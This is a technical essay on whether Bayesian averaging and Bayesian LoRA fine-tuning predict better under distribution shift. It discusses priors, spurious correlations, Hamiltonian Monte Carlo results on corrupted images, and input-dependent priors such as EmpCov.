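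When the ensemble was trained on STEM questions, AUROC was below 0.5 for both scores, so the adapters tended to disagree more about new STEM questions than about questions from the two datasets they had never trained on. Balabanov and Linander suggest that STEM questions are harder for the model, and that it retained what it had learned about the other subjects in pretraining. In such a test, questions are out-of-distribution relative to the fine-tuning set, but a pretrained model may know them better than the questions it was fine-tuned on.

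## Why might Bayesian averaging predict better under shift?

When plausible weight settings give different predictions for an unfamiliar input, the difference can serve as a warning. Advocates of Bayesian deep learning also expect averaging over those settings to improve the predictions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, start from the observation that training data usually underspecify a large neural network. Many weight settings fit the data about equally well but explain them differently, and can give different predictions on new inputs. Bayesian averaging uses all of these explanations instead of the single one that a point estimate provides.

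Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation adds a prior but still commits to a single setting of the weights. Wilson (2020) points out in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that a flat prior does not change which weights MAP selects, but it can have a large effect on the average, which includes every setting that fits the data.

Averaging changes little if the posterior has one sharp peak, or if all the probable weight settings make the same predictions. The gains should therefore be largest for flexible networks trained on little data, on inputs where the probable settings disagree. Fine-tuning a large adapter on a few hundred examples seems to fit this description. However, having many weights doesn't guarantee a large gain, because many weight settings can compute the same function.

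Wilson and Izmailov expect gains in both calibration and accuracy. They regard neglect of epistemic uncertainty as the fundamental reason ordinary networks are overconfident. Accuracy should improve because averaging good models that make different mistakes can cancel some of those mistakes. Suppose three equally confident models each answer 70% of a set of shifted two-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their average is right whenever at least two of them are, which happens 78% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, accuracy stays at 70%. If each model is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, averaging lowers accuracy to 35%.

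Bayesian averaging also assumes that exactly one weight setting is correct and that the only uncertainty is which one. Wilson notes that if the truth is a combination of several settings, the average may get worse as data accumulate. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but one hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the only other gives it 0.1. Before any flips, with equal weights, the average is 0.5, which is correct. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the posterior odds are $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of the first hypothesis. The average is now 0.9, and its expected NLL has risen from 0.69 to 1.20. Wilson and Izmailov think this matters less for neural networks, which are flexible enough that a single weight setting can often represent a complicated truth.

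### What Bayesian optimality guarantees

Bayesian averaging has a formal guarantee, and Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes if you only train*, derives it as the solution to an optimisation problem. Let $\theta$ be the unknown true parameters of the process that generates the labels. A forecaster must choose probabilities $Q(y \mid x)$ for an input $x$, and NLL measures the result. Since $\theta$ is unknown, the forecaster averages the expected NLL over the posterior:

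$$-\sum_y \bar p(y \mid x) \log Q(y \mid x) = H[\bar p] + \text{KL}\left[\bar p \,\|\, Q\right]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the Bayesian model average. The entropy $H[\bar p]$ doesn't depend on the forecast $Q$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $Q = \bar p$, so $\bar p$ has the lowest expected NLL of any forecast. By a similar argument, choosing the most probable answer under $\bar p$ maximises expected accuracy.

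The calculation holds separately for every input $x$, whether or not $x$ resembles the training data. The guarantee therefore still holds under covariate shift, provided that the rule from inputs to labels stays the same and the choice of new inputs reveals nothing further about $\theta$. But the guarantee is only for the average over the posterior for $\theta$. Any actual deployment has one true $\theta$ and one particular shift, and a point estimate may do better there.

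The guarantee also requires that some weight setting represent the true process and that the prior reflect how probable different processes really are. On familiar inputs, a poor prior has limited effect because enough data will override it. On shifted inputs, predictions can depend on aspects of the weights that the training data never constrained, where the posterior stays the same as the prior. A poor prior can therefore go unnoticed on ordinary test data and still make predictions worse after the shift.

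Computing the average more accurately would not correct a wrong prior. Wilson and Izmailov, two of the approach's main advocates, accept in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021) that a closer approximation to the Bayesian average can harm generalisation when training and test data come from different distributions.

### A causal rule and a spurious rule

Consider again the photographs in which cows stand on grass and camels on sand. One weight setting classifies by the shape of the animal, which is the causal rule, and another by the background, which is the spurious rule. Both fit every training photograph equally well, and each has a posterior probability of 0.5. For a cow on a beach, the causal rule gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 and the spurious rule gives it 0.1. The Bayesian average is

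$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

The NLL of this average is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. The two rules have NLLs of 0.11 and 2.30, with a mean of 1.20. The NLL of the averaged probabilities is never higher than this mean, because $-\log p$ is convex (Jensen's inequality). The average therefore beats picking one rule at random, in expectation. However, a point estimate that happened to settle on the causal rule would have an NLL of only 0.11.

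The average also gives "cow" and "camel" equal probability, so its accuracy is no better than a coin flip. The next table varies the posterior weight of the causal rule.

| Weight of causal rule | Average probability of "cow" | NLL of average | Mean NLL of the rules, by weight | NLL of the more probable rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 1.35 | 1.86 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.11 or 2.30 |
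| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The average classifies the cow correctly only when the causal rule has more than half the weight. Because the two rules are so symmetrical, the average gives the same answer as the more probable rule alone. It gives that answer with less confidence, whether right or wrong, which reduces the penalty when the answer is wrong.

Averaging can improve accuracy over MAP when most of the posterior's probability lies away from its highest peak. Suppose the spurious rule's peak is ten times as high as the causal rule's, but the causal rule occupies forty times the volume of weight space. MAP selects the spurious rule, while the average gives the causal rule a weight of 40/(40 + 10), or 0.8, and answers "cow". Wilson and Izmailov expect something like this to be common, because broad regions of low loss dominate the average and tend to contain models that generalise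 well. But if the spurious rule were easier for the network to represent, it might occupy the larger volume, and averaging could then replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Averaging and training with noise

A Bayesian method can outperform plain fine-tuning even if averaging contributes nothing. BLoB and IVON compute gradients at randomly perturbed weights, which changes where training ends. If $L$ is the training loss, $m$ the mean weights, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of the noise on weight $i$ and $c_i$ the curvature of the loss along that weight, then for small noise

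$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(m + \sigma\epsilon)\right] \approx L(m) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i$$

Training on the left side therefore penalises sharp curvature. For example, a single weight might have two minima, a sharp one with a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 1,000, and a flat one with a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 10. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the expected loss is 0.150 at the sharp minimum and 0.1205 at the flat one, so the flat minimum is now better. BLoB and IVON adjust the noise during training and could reduce it at the sharp minimum, but the KL term in their objective penalises very narrow distributions.

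Training with noise can produce mean weights that predict better even without averaging, and using them takes only one forward pass. Comparing these weights with weights trained without noise measures the effect of the noisy training, while comparing them with predictions averaged over posterior samples measures the effect of averaging. Laplace-LoRA and TFB keep the trained adapter as the centre of the distribution, so any improvement from them must come from averaging.

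An experiment by Wilson and Izmailov comes close to separating these effects under shift. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. They compared MultiSWAG, which draws 20 samples from each Gaussian, with MultiSWA, which uses only their centres. With only a few training runs, both had lower NLL than a deep ensemble at every intensity of blur. At high intensities MultiSWAG was clearly the best, even when the ensemble had many members.

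Better centres therefore helped, and sampling around them helped further on heavily blurred images. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noisy training, because the centres come from averaging weights and MultiSWA still averages several models' predictions. We also can't tell from NLL how much of the gain was in accuracy.

Whether flatness itself causes better generalisation is less certain. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves the adapter's product $BA$ unchanged, so every prediction stays the same. Yet the curvature becomes 100 times larger with respect to $A$ and 100 times smaller with respect to $B$. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that rescaling can create flat solutions that generalise poorly. They consider a flat region useful when it contains models that perform well but make different predictions on test data.

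Flatness also describes the loss on the training data, where the background rule works perfectly, so a model at a flat minimum can still rely on the background. Ordinary training choices can affect this reliance without any posterior. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that high learning rates made networks more robust to such correlations across several datasets and models. If researchers tune the learning rate only for the Bayesian method, they could attribute to the posterior a gain that came from the learning rate.

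### When every sample shares the same mistake

Bayesian averaging can hedge between a causal and a spurious rule only if the posterior contains both. Commenters debated this point in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. One commenter argued that neural networks often put too much weight on one of several patterns that fit the training data. The examples included a network meant to tell types of tank apart that learned to tell night from day, and an agent meant to collect coins that learned to go right. In the commenter's view, Bayesian methods keep track of all the plausible patterns, which makes such failures less likely, or at least detectable.

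A critic in the same discussion replied that the outcome depends on the prior. With the prior implied by an ordinary neural network, many of the networks in the posterior would have learned the same spurious correlation, so sampling several of them would help about as much as training an ensemble. The critic also asked why someone with a better prior wouldn't use it to regularise an ordinary network instead.

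If the coin-collecting agent always found the coin at the right-hand end in training, "go right" and "go to the coin" both earn full reward. Suppose "go right" is easier to represent and has 99.9% of the posterior probability. Ten independent samples will then all go right with a probability of 0.99. When the coin moves to the left, they will appear confident because they agree, but the action will be wrong. Even exact averaging wouldn't help much, because "go to the coin" has only 0.1% of the weight. If it had 10%, ten samples would still miss it about a third of the time.

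Adapters may be especially prone to this problem. All posterior samples share the same frozen weights, so if the pretrained features represent the background more clearly than the animal, training pushes every adapter towards using the background. Most of the methods for adapters also sample from a Gaussian around one solution, and Wilson and Izmailov note that such samples typically give very similar models. An ensemble from separate training runs is more varied, but its members can still learn the same shortcut.

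The defender of Bayesian methods conceded that a Bayesian learner with a neural network's prior should, in the limit, behave much like a very large ensemble. Any remaining advantages would be practical or theoretical; for example, a Bayesian algorithm might approximate that ensemble with less computation or be easier to prove theorems about. These are reasons to study the approach, but they do not show that its posterior will include the right rule.

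### What the prior has to supply

Bayes' rule makes the dependence on the prior explicit. For a causal rule $c$ and a spurious rule $s$,

$$\frac{p(c \mid D)}{p(s \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid c)}{p(D \mid s)} \times \frac{p(c)}{p(s)}$$

If the rules give the same probabilities on all the training data, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A million more photographs of cows on grass would not change those odds. Similarly, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without additional assumptions, performance on the training distribution cannot identify which trained model is best for OOD use.

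One informative example can change the odds considerably. If the training set contains a cow on a beach, and the causal rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 while the spurious rule gives it 0.1, prior odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1 in favour of the causal rule. The averaged probability of the correct label for the next cow on a beach is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. However, a flexible network can also learn a third rule, which uses the background in general and memorises the exception. This rule fits the beach photograph as well as the causal rule does, and only the prior can make it less probable.

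MAP estimation, a form of regularisation, also includes the prior, so a point estimate can use much of the same information as Bayesian averaging. But MAP picks the highest point of the posterior, regardless of how much probability mass surrounds it, and it can't combine predictions from the different rules that remain plausible. If the prior strongly favours the causal rule, both approaches will use that rule and averaging will add little.

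Writing down a useful prior is difficult because nobody has meaningful beliefs about individual weights. Wilson stresses that the prior over functions is what matters, and the architecture and the distribution over weights together determine it. A vague prior over the weights of a convolutional network still favours functions suited to images, but it does not favour functions that rely on the animal over those that rely on the grass.

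### Priors centred on the pretrained weights

Pretraining can supply the missing information. A network pretrained on images of cows in many settings may already separate animals from backgrounds, even if the fine-tuning photographs do not separate the two. A simple way to use this knowledge is a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights, which penalises each weight for moving away from its pretrained value. This extends the recursion that Duffield and colleagues describe, with the posterior from pretraining as the prior for fine-tuning.

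For example, a weight might have a pretrained value of 2 and a prior centred there with a variance of 0.04, or a precision of 25. If the fine-tuning data point to a value of 3 with a precision of 10,000, the posterior mean is 2.998 and the prior hardly matters. If they point weakly to −1, with a precision of 5, the posterior mean is 1.5, whereas plain fine-tuning would eventually move the weight to −1. If the data contain no information about the weight, both plain fine-tuning and this prior leave it at 2. A prior centred on zero would pull it towards 0 and erase what the network had learned.

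Plain fine-tuning already preserves some pretrained knowledge because it starts from the pretrained weights. The pretrained prior adds protection against weak or noisy evidence and a measure of how uncertain each weight remains. For LoRA adapters, weight decay gives similar protection, but it applies the same penalty strength to every entry and doesn't account for which changes would damage pretrained knowledge the most.

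Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, obtain that record from pretraining. They fit a SWAG Gaussian to the weights at the end of pretraining, which gives the prior a covariance as well as a centre. They widen this Gaussian because the new task differs from the old one, then use it as the prior for Bayesian inference on the new task. The prior contains no information from the new labels, so using it doesn't count them twice. It changes the loss throughout training, whereas pretrained starting values only affect where optimisation begins. On image classification and segmentation, this approach outperformed standard transfer learning and needed less data.

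Such a prior helps under shift only to the extent that pretraining covered what the fine-tuning data omit. If most cows in the pretraining photographs also stood on grass, the prior may favour relying on the background too. The widening factor also matters, because a very wide prior gives little protection and a very narrow one prevents the network from learning the task. MAP can use the same prior, so showing that averaging helped requires a comparison with the MAP estimate under that prior, not only with plain fine-tuning.

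### Does one pass over the data make Bayes unnecessary?

Aitchison argues that Bayesian methods have little to offer when a network sees each example only once. When a flexible network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, it can reduce the loss to zero by giving every observed label a probability of 1, even when the labels are partly random. It then becomes overconfident on new data, which Bayesian averaging can mitigate.

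In a single epoch, or pass through the data, each batch is a new sample from the data-generating process and is independent of the current weights, because the network has not trained on it before. The average gradient over possible batches is therefore the gradient of the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. Bayesian averaging minimises the expectation of this same loss under the posterior. Aitchison concludes that there is no good reason to expect Bayesian averaging to improve calibration in a data-rich, single-epoch setting, and cites the good calibration of the pretrained GPT-4 as consistent with this.

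The "data-rich" condition is essential. For example, we can estimate the probability of heads by keeping a running average of coin flips. Each new flip $y_n$ moves the estimate $p$ by $(y_n - p)/n$, which is a rescaled gradient step on the NLL, and no flip appears twice. After three heads in three flips, the estimate is 1, so it predicts another head with certainty. Bayesian averaging with a uniform prior gives 0.8. A single pass makes the gradients unbiased, but it can't remove the error from having seen only three flips.

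Aitchison's argument also concerns overfitting, not underspecification. The true expected loss is an average over the training distribution, so if all the cows in that distribution stand on grass, the shape rule and the background rule can have the same expected loss, in which case one pass over unlimited data will not distinguish them. The argument therefore doesn't establish whether averaging helps under shift.

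The argument does not apply to most small fine-tuning sets. The usual run on WinoGrande-Small makes many passes over the same 640 examples, so after the first pass the batches are no longer independent of the weights. Stopping after one pass would avoid the repetition but leave only 160 updates with four examples each, which may be too few to learn the task. Aitchison explicitly exempts cases where good performance requires several epochs, and also co-authored Laplace-LoRA, which was built for fine-tuning. The argument is stronger for a team that fine-tunes on millions of fresh examples, where any remaining benefit of averaging would have to come mainly from inputs that those examples do not cover.

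## Why can a more exact posterior predict worse under shift?

The argument for Bayesian averaging applies to the true posterior, which practical methods only approximate. If poor approximation were limiting their performance, a more accurate posterior should predict better on shifted data. Two studies from 2021 tested this on networks trained from scratch, using a sampler that needs far too much computation for ordinary use. The sampled networks predicted at least as well as ordinary ones on familiar images, but much worse on many kinds of shifted images.

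### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats a weight setting as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape. The height of the landscape is minus the log posterior, so probable settings lie in valleys. With a momentum $m$, the particle's total energy is

$$E(w, m) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$$

Each new sample takes four steps:

1. Draw a random momentum from a standard Gaussian.
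2. Follow the particle's motion in many small steps, using the gradient of the log posterior.
3. Compute the change in energy, $\Delta E$. Exact motion would conserve energy, but finite steps introduce small errors.
4. Move to the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta E})$, and otherwise record the old position again.

The last step corrects for the errors, so a long enough chain of samples follows the exact posterior, whatever its shape. But every small step requires computing a gradient over the whole training set.

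Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialised chips to run HMC on a 20-layer image classifier with 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images. They intended HMC as a measuring tool, not as a practical method. Each sample took 70,248 small steps. They ran three chains and discarded the first 50 samples of each, which left 720 samples in total. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for ordinary training of the same network.

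### Accuracy before and after the shift

On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the sampled network was 90.7% accurate, over 5 percentage points above the MAP estimate and slightly above the 90.5% of an ensemble of 50 networks. It also detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the ensemble, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.853 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 against 0.853 on SVHN.

The ranking changed when Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues applied 16 kinds of corruption to the test images. The ensemble was consistently more accurate than the sampled network, and at high intensities even a single ordinarily trained network was more accurate. Under the strongest pixelation, which left the pictures recognisable to a person, the sampled network scored 44% and the MAP estimate 69%. Calibration suffered less than accuracy. The sampled network had better calibration and NLL than the single network on most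 corruptions, but at the highest intensity its NLL was slightly worse on average.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues looked for the cause in a follow-up study, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They used smaller networks, which allowed many more runs. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the other was a small convolutional network. They ran a single HMC chain for each and kept 90 samples. The table gives the fully connected network's accuracy on MNIST, including results for a mean-field approximation, a Gaussian without correlations between weights.

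| MNIST test images | MAP | Mean-field Gaussian | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Increased brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

HMC had mixed results when the domain changed. With a convolutional network trained on MNIST and tested on the house numbers of SVHN, HMC was nearly 20 points less accurate than both MAP and an ensemble of ten, but with the fully connected network all the methods did about equally well. On STL-10, a photograph dataset that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, HMC did better than a single MAP network but clearly worse than the ensemble.

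HMC also beat MAP on a test of spurious correlations, in which ten pixels revealed the label during training but not during testing. With the fully connected network, HMC reached 90.8% accuracy and MAP 88.7%. With the convolutional network, HMC reached 64.3% and MAP 48.6%, while the ensemble reached 73.0%. These results fit the argument that averaging can hedge between a causal and a spurious rule, so HMC's poor performance on noisy images must have a cause other than spurious correlations.

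### Weights that the data never constrain

The corners of MNIST images are always black, so the corresponding inputs are always zero. Take one such input and the weight $w$ that connects it to a unit in the first layer. In training, $w$ only ever multiplies zero, so the likelihood is the same whatever its value. If the prior also treats $w$ as independent of the remaining weights $w_{\text{rest}}$, the posterior splits into two factors:

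$$p(w, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) = p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D)\; p(w)$$

Lemma 1 of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues shows that the posterior for $w$ is the same as its prior, so more images with black corners would not narrow it. In every posterior sample, $w$ is therefore a random draw from the prior, while MAP sets $w$ to the prior's peak, which is normally zero.

By Proposition 1, when a test image has a non-zero value in that corner, the Bayesian average depends on the value but the MAP prediction does not. Suppose 100 inputs were always zero in training and each weight on them has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value used for the Gaussian prior on MNIST. If all 100 inputs become 1, each unit in the first layer receives the sum of 100 random weights, which has a variance of 100 × 0.01 = 1. Every unit therefore gets noise with a standard deviation of 1. Under MAP, these inputs add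 nothing because their weights are zero.

This noise has zero mean, so in Bayesian linear regression it cancels in the average, and the averaged prediction equals the MAP prediction with a wider error bar. A ReLU unit prevents this cancellation by setting negative values to zero. A unit whose total input is 0 normally outputs 0, but with noise of standard deviation 1 its average output is 0.40. Later layers then receive values that did not occur in training. In the formal version of the proposition, a large enough value in the dead input can outweigh everything else, so that each sampled network's answer depends on its random weights and not on the digit.

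The same problem arises from any fixed linear relation between inputs, so removing inputs that are always zero is easy but not enough. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $x$. Their contribution to a unit is $w_1 x + w_2 x = (w_1 + w_2)\,x$, so the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. If noise changes the pixels to $x + 1$ and $x - 1$, their contribution changes by $w_1 - w_2$, which has a standard deviation of 0.14 under the same prior. With MAP, the change is zero because the two weights are equal, which gives the highest prior density for a given sum.

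Proposition 2 extends the lemma to any training set in which some weighted sum of the inputs is constant. Rotating the inputs can turn this sum into a single input that is always zero, so the lemma applies again. Convolutional layers slide the same small filter over the whole image, so a black corner does no harm by itself. But they have the same weakness if some weighted sum of the values in a patch is the same for every patch the filter covers.

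An experiment by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues directly supports this explanation. They found the directions in which MNIST images vary least and measured the first-layer weights along them. The weights sampled by HMC matched the prior almost exactly, and the MAP weights were close to zero. When they added noise to the test images along only the 50 least variable directions, the HMC network performed worse but the MAP network did not. When they instead added noise along the 50 most variable directions, the two networks were about equally robust.

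The mechanism also helps predict which corruptions do harm. Random noise should do harm because it breaks linear relations between pixels. Moving a digit sideways leaves small patches mostly unchanged, and the convolutional HMC network performed well on these images.

A very small training set can cause the same problem without a deliberate shift, because fewer examples leave more directions unconstrained. With 50 MNIST training images, HMC scored 53.4% on the ordinary test set and MAP scored 66.4%. With 1,000 images, their scores were nearly equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

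### Why cruder approximations escape

Deep ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout are more robust under shift than a more exact posterior because they don't let unconstrained weights vary as widely as the prior allows, as Bayes' rule requires. A deep ensemble averages several MAP solutions, each with near-zero weights in the unconstrained directions. SWAG fits its Gaussian to the path of training, where weight decay has already shrunk those weights, so its variance in those directions is small. Monte Carlo dropout starts from a network that is close to a MAP solution.

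Weight decay or small starting values protect the MAP estimate. The data provide no gradient for a weight they don't constrain, so without a penalty that weight stays at its starting value. In tests without weight decay, ordinary training was still fairly robust when the initial weights were small, but it did worse on most corruptions as the initial weights were made larger.

Mean-field variational inference partly avoids this problem because of a different error. It underestimates the variance of correlated weights, such as those on the two equal pixels, and so removes most of the noise. This does not help with a pixel that is always black, because the weight on that pixel is uncorrelated with the others and the approximation copies its prior. That may be why the mean-field network falls between HMC and MAP on Gaussian noise. A Gaussian approximation with a full covariance matrix would have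 the whole problem.

So when a Bayesian method that uses little compute does well under shift, we can't conclude that a more faithful version would do even better. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* gives another reason for caution. It tested variational inference, Laplace approximations, SWAG and a stochastic-gradient sampler, and found that all of them update inconsistently and forget old data when they learn in sequence.

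A step towards a fuller posterior can also help under shift. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) added a distribution around each member of an ensemble. In large ensembles, this worsened predictions on familiar data but slightly improved scores on unfamiliar data, the reverse of the HMC pattern.

### Cold posteriors

A cold posterior is a deliberately sharpened one. It raises the posterior to a power set by a temperature $T$ below 1:

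$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior, and as $T$ approaches zero it concentrates on the MAP estimate. (Temperature scaling, by contrast, leaves the distribution over weights unchanged.)

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, argued that the ordinary posterior predicts worse than standard training even on familiar data, and that only cooling it, by lowering the temperature $T$ below 1, fixes this. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced much of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. When they reran the earlier code on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6%. Without augmentation, the same change reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 80.8%. Augmentation trains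 the network on more data than the likelihood accounts for, which may justify a sharper posterior.

Under shift, cooling helps more directly by narrowing the prior. Raising a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$ to the power $1/T$ gives a Gaussian of variance $T\alpha^2$. At $T = 0.01$, the 100 unconstrained weights in the earlier example each have a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the noise reaching each unit falls from 1 to 0.1. On noisy MNIST images, a temperature of 0.001 brought HMC up to the accuracy of ordinary training.

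Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 improved accuracy on some kinds of noise but reduced it on brightened and striped MNIST images, with no significant gain on average. On CIFAR-10, it noticeably reduced accuracy on unchanged images. Cooling reduces both useful and harmful variation between samples.

Sampling is also harder at low temperatures. When Wenzel and colleagues checked HMC on small networks, it appeared to converge at temperatures between 0.05 and 1. Below 0.05, the diagnostics worsened for networks with two or three layers. Some results for cold posteriors may therefore reflect a less accurate sampler as well as a sharper target.

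### Priors that depend on the training inputs

If the prior supplies the noise, a better prior should remove it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried several standard alternatives to the Gaussian, including heavy-tailed ones, and none closed the gap to MAP on all the corruptions. They then designed a prior for the first layer called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance:

$$p(w^1) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma_x + \epsilon I)$$

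Here $w^1$ holds the weights from the inputs to one unit, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The prior variance is only $\epsilon$ along any direction in which the training inputs never vary. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the noise in the 100-input example falls from 1 to 0.01, while weights on inputs that do vary keep a wide prior. The prior does not depend on the labels, so they are not counted twice.

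On most shifts, EmpCov improved the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, particularly when the domain changed. With the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. It barely helped with brightness and fog, where one HMC network had fallen to chance accuracy while the ensemble stayed above 90%.

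Brightness and fog raise the average pixel value, and a convolutional filter multiplies a uniform increase by the sum of its weights. A second prior, SumFilter, therefore pulls that sum towards zero. With it, HMC matched or beat MAP on every MNIST corruption except impulse noise and edge images. Unlike EmpCov, it did not improve performance on Gaussian noise.

Each of these priors fixes a particular kind of failure, and some failures remained. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, HMC with EmpCov was still worse than MAP. In the test with ten misleading pixels, EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. A prior based on how much inputs vary cannot distinguish causal features from spurious ones, and those pixels varied a great deal in training, so EmpCov allowed large weights on them.

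EmpCov may also weaken OOD detection, although this is an inference from the formula. The random weights that worsen predictions on an unusual image also make the posterior samples disagree about it, and the prior removes both effects.

### Did the chains sample the posterior?

Lucius Bushnaq rejects the first study's interpretation in an online post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. In his view, exact Bayesian updating is the best way to learn from data, so ordinary training should do no better. He argues that networks generalise well because simple functions occupy far more of weight space than complicated ones, and that a correct sampler would therefore spend most of its time in the large regions that simple functions occupy. He suspects that the HMC chains jumped quickly between regions and gave too much weight to small ones, which generalise poorly.

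His summary of the results is too broad. He writes that the sampled networks generalise worse than ordinarily trained ones, but on familiar CIFAR-10 images they were over 5 points better than a single network. They did worse only under shift, where Bayesian averaging isn't optimal unless the prior suits the shifted inputs, so the results don't contradict the theory he defends.

Bushnaq's doubt about the sampler is better supported. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues checked their chains with a standard statistic, $\hat R$, which compares the variance of the pooled samples with the average variance within one chain. A value near 1 suggests that the chains sample the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the values for the predicted probabilities were below 1.1. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large, and the researchers themselves concluded that the chains sampled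 different distributions in weight space. Bushnaq argues that agreement between predictions is not enough, because the posterior is a distribution over weights.

Disagreement between weights isn't conclusive either. Different weights can give identical predictions, as when both matrices of an adapter change sign, so two chains could fail the test in weight space without affecting the average. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) concludes that such symmetries, together with large differences between layers, make the classical diagnostics unhelpful for Bayesian neural networks. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern of good mixing in predictions and weaker mixing in weights. Adjustments that improved mixing in weights made no appreciable difference to predictive performance.

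In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) re-examined the three published CIFAR-10 chains. All three predicted the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for less than 60% of the images under some corruptions. To test whether the limited number of samples could explain this disagreement, the researchers built artificial chains by resampling one real chain. These agreed on more than 94% of images, whether or not the images were corrupted. Each real chain had evidently missed part of the posterior, and this affected predictions most under shift. The 44% figure for pixelated images might have been different with more chains.

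Lemma 1, however, doesn't depend on the sampler, because it concerns the exact posterior and its proof uses only Bayes' rule. Unconstrained directions are also the easiest part of the posterior to sample. In those directions the posterior is a Gaussian as wide as the prior, and the two studies chose the length of each HMC trajectory to produce an independent draw from that distribution. Poor mixing in other directions would not affect these draws.

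Bushnaq's argument from volume does not rule out the noise either. To ignore 100 inputs that were black in training, a unit needs 100 weights close to zero. Under the prior in the earlier example, the chance that all 100 lie within 0.01 of zero is about 1 in $10^{110}$. Networks that respond randomly to those inputs fill almost all the volume, so a perfect sampler would return them too. Better sampling could still change how much the noise reduces accuracy.

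### Could the same thing happen to an adapter?

Both 2021 studies trained every weight from scratch, so their results may not apply to fine-tuning. The following argument is an inference from the lemma. A LoRA adapter adds $BAx$ to the output of a layer, where $x$ is the layer's list of features. Suppose the features of every fine-tuning example have no component along a direction $u$. Then $Au$ has no effect on the likelihood, and if the entries of $A$ have independent Gaussian priors, $Au$ keeps its prior distribution. If a new input has a component of 5 along $u$ and the prior standard deviation is 0.1, each of the adapter's $r$ internal values receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. $B$ then passes this noise on to the rest of the model.

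Small fine-tuning sets could leave many such directions. If a Bayesian last layer receives 4,096 features per example, the 640 training examples of WinoGrande-Small span at most 640 directions and leave at least 3,456 unconstrained. Adapters inside a language model process every token of every example, so completely unused directions are less likely, though there may be many in which the features hardly vary. The lemma also applies most cleanly to the first adapted layer, because the features that reach later layers depend on the random weights before them.

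The frozen model should limit the damage. $W_0$ still processes an unfamiliar feature as it did after pretraining, so the adapter adds noise to a working network, whereas in the 2021 experiments all the weights were sampled. Sampling only some of the weights may even help. Sharma and colleagues ran HMC on increasingly large subsets of a small network's weights and fixed the others at their MAP values. On test data from a gap in the range of one input, sampling more weights first improved the predictions and then made them worse.

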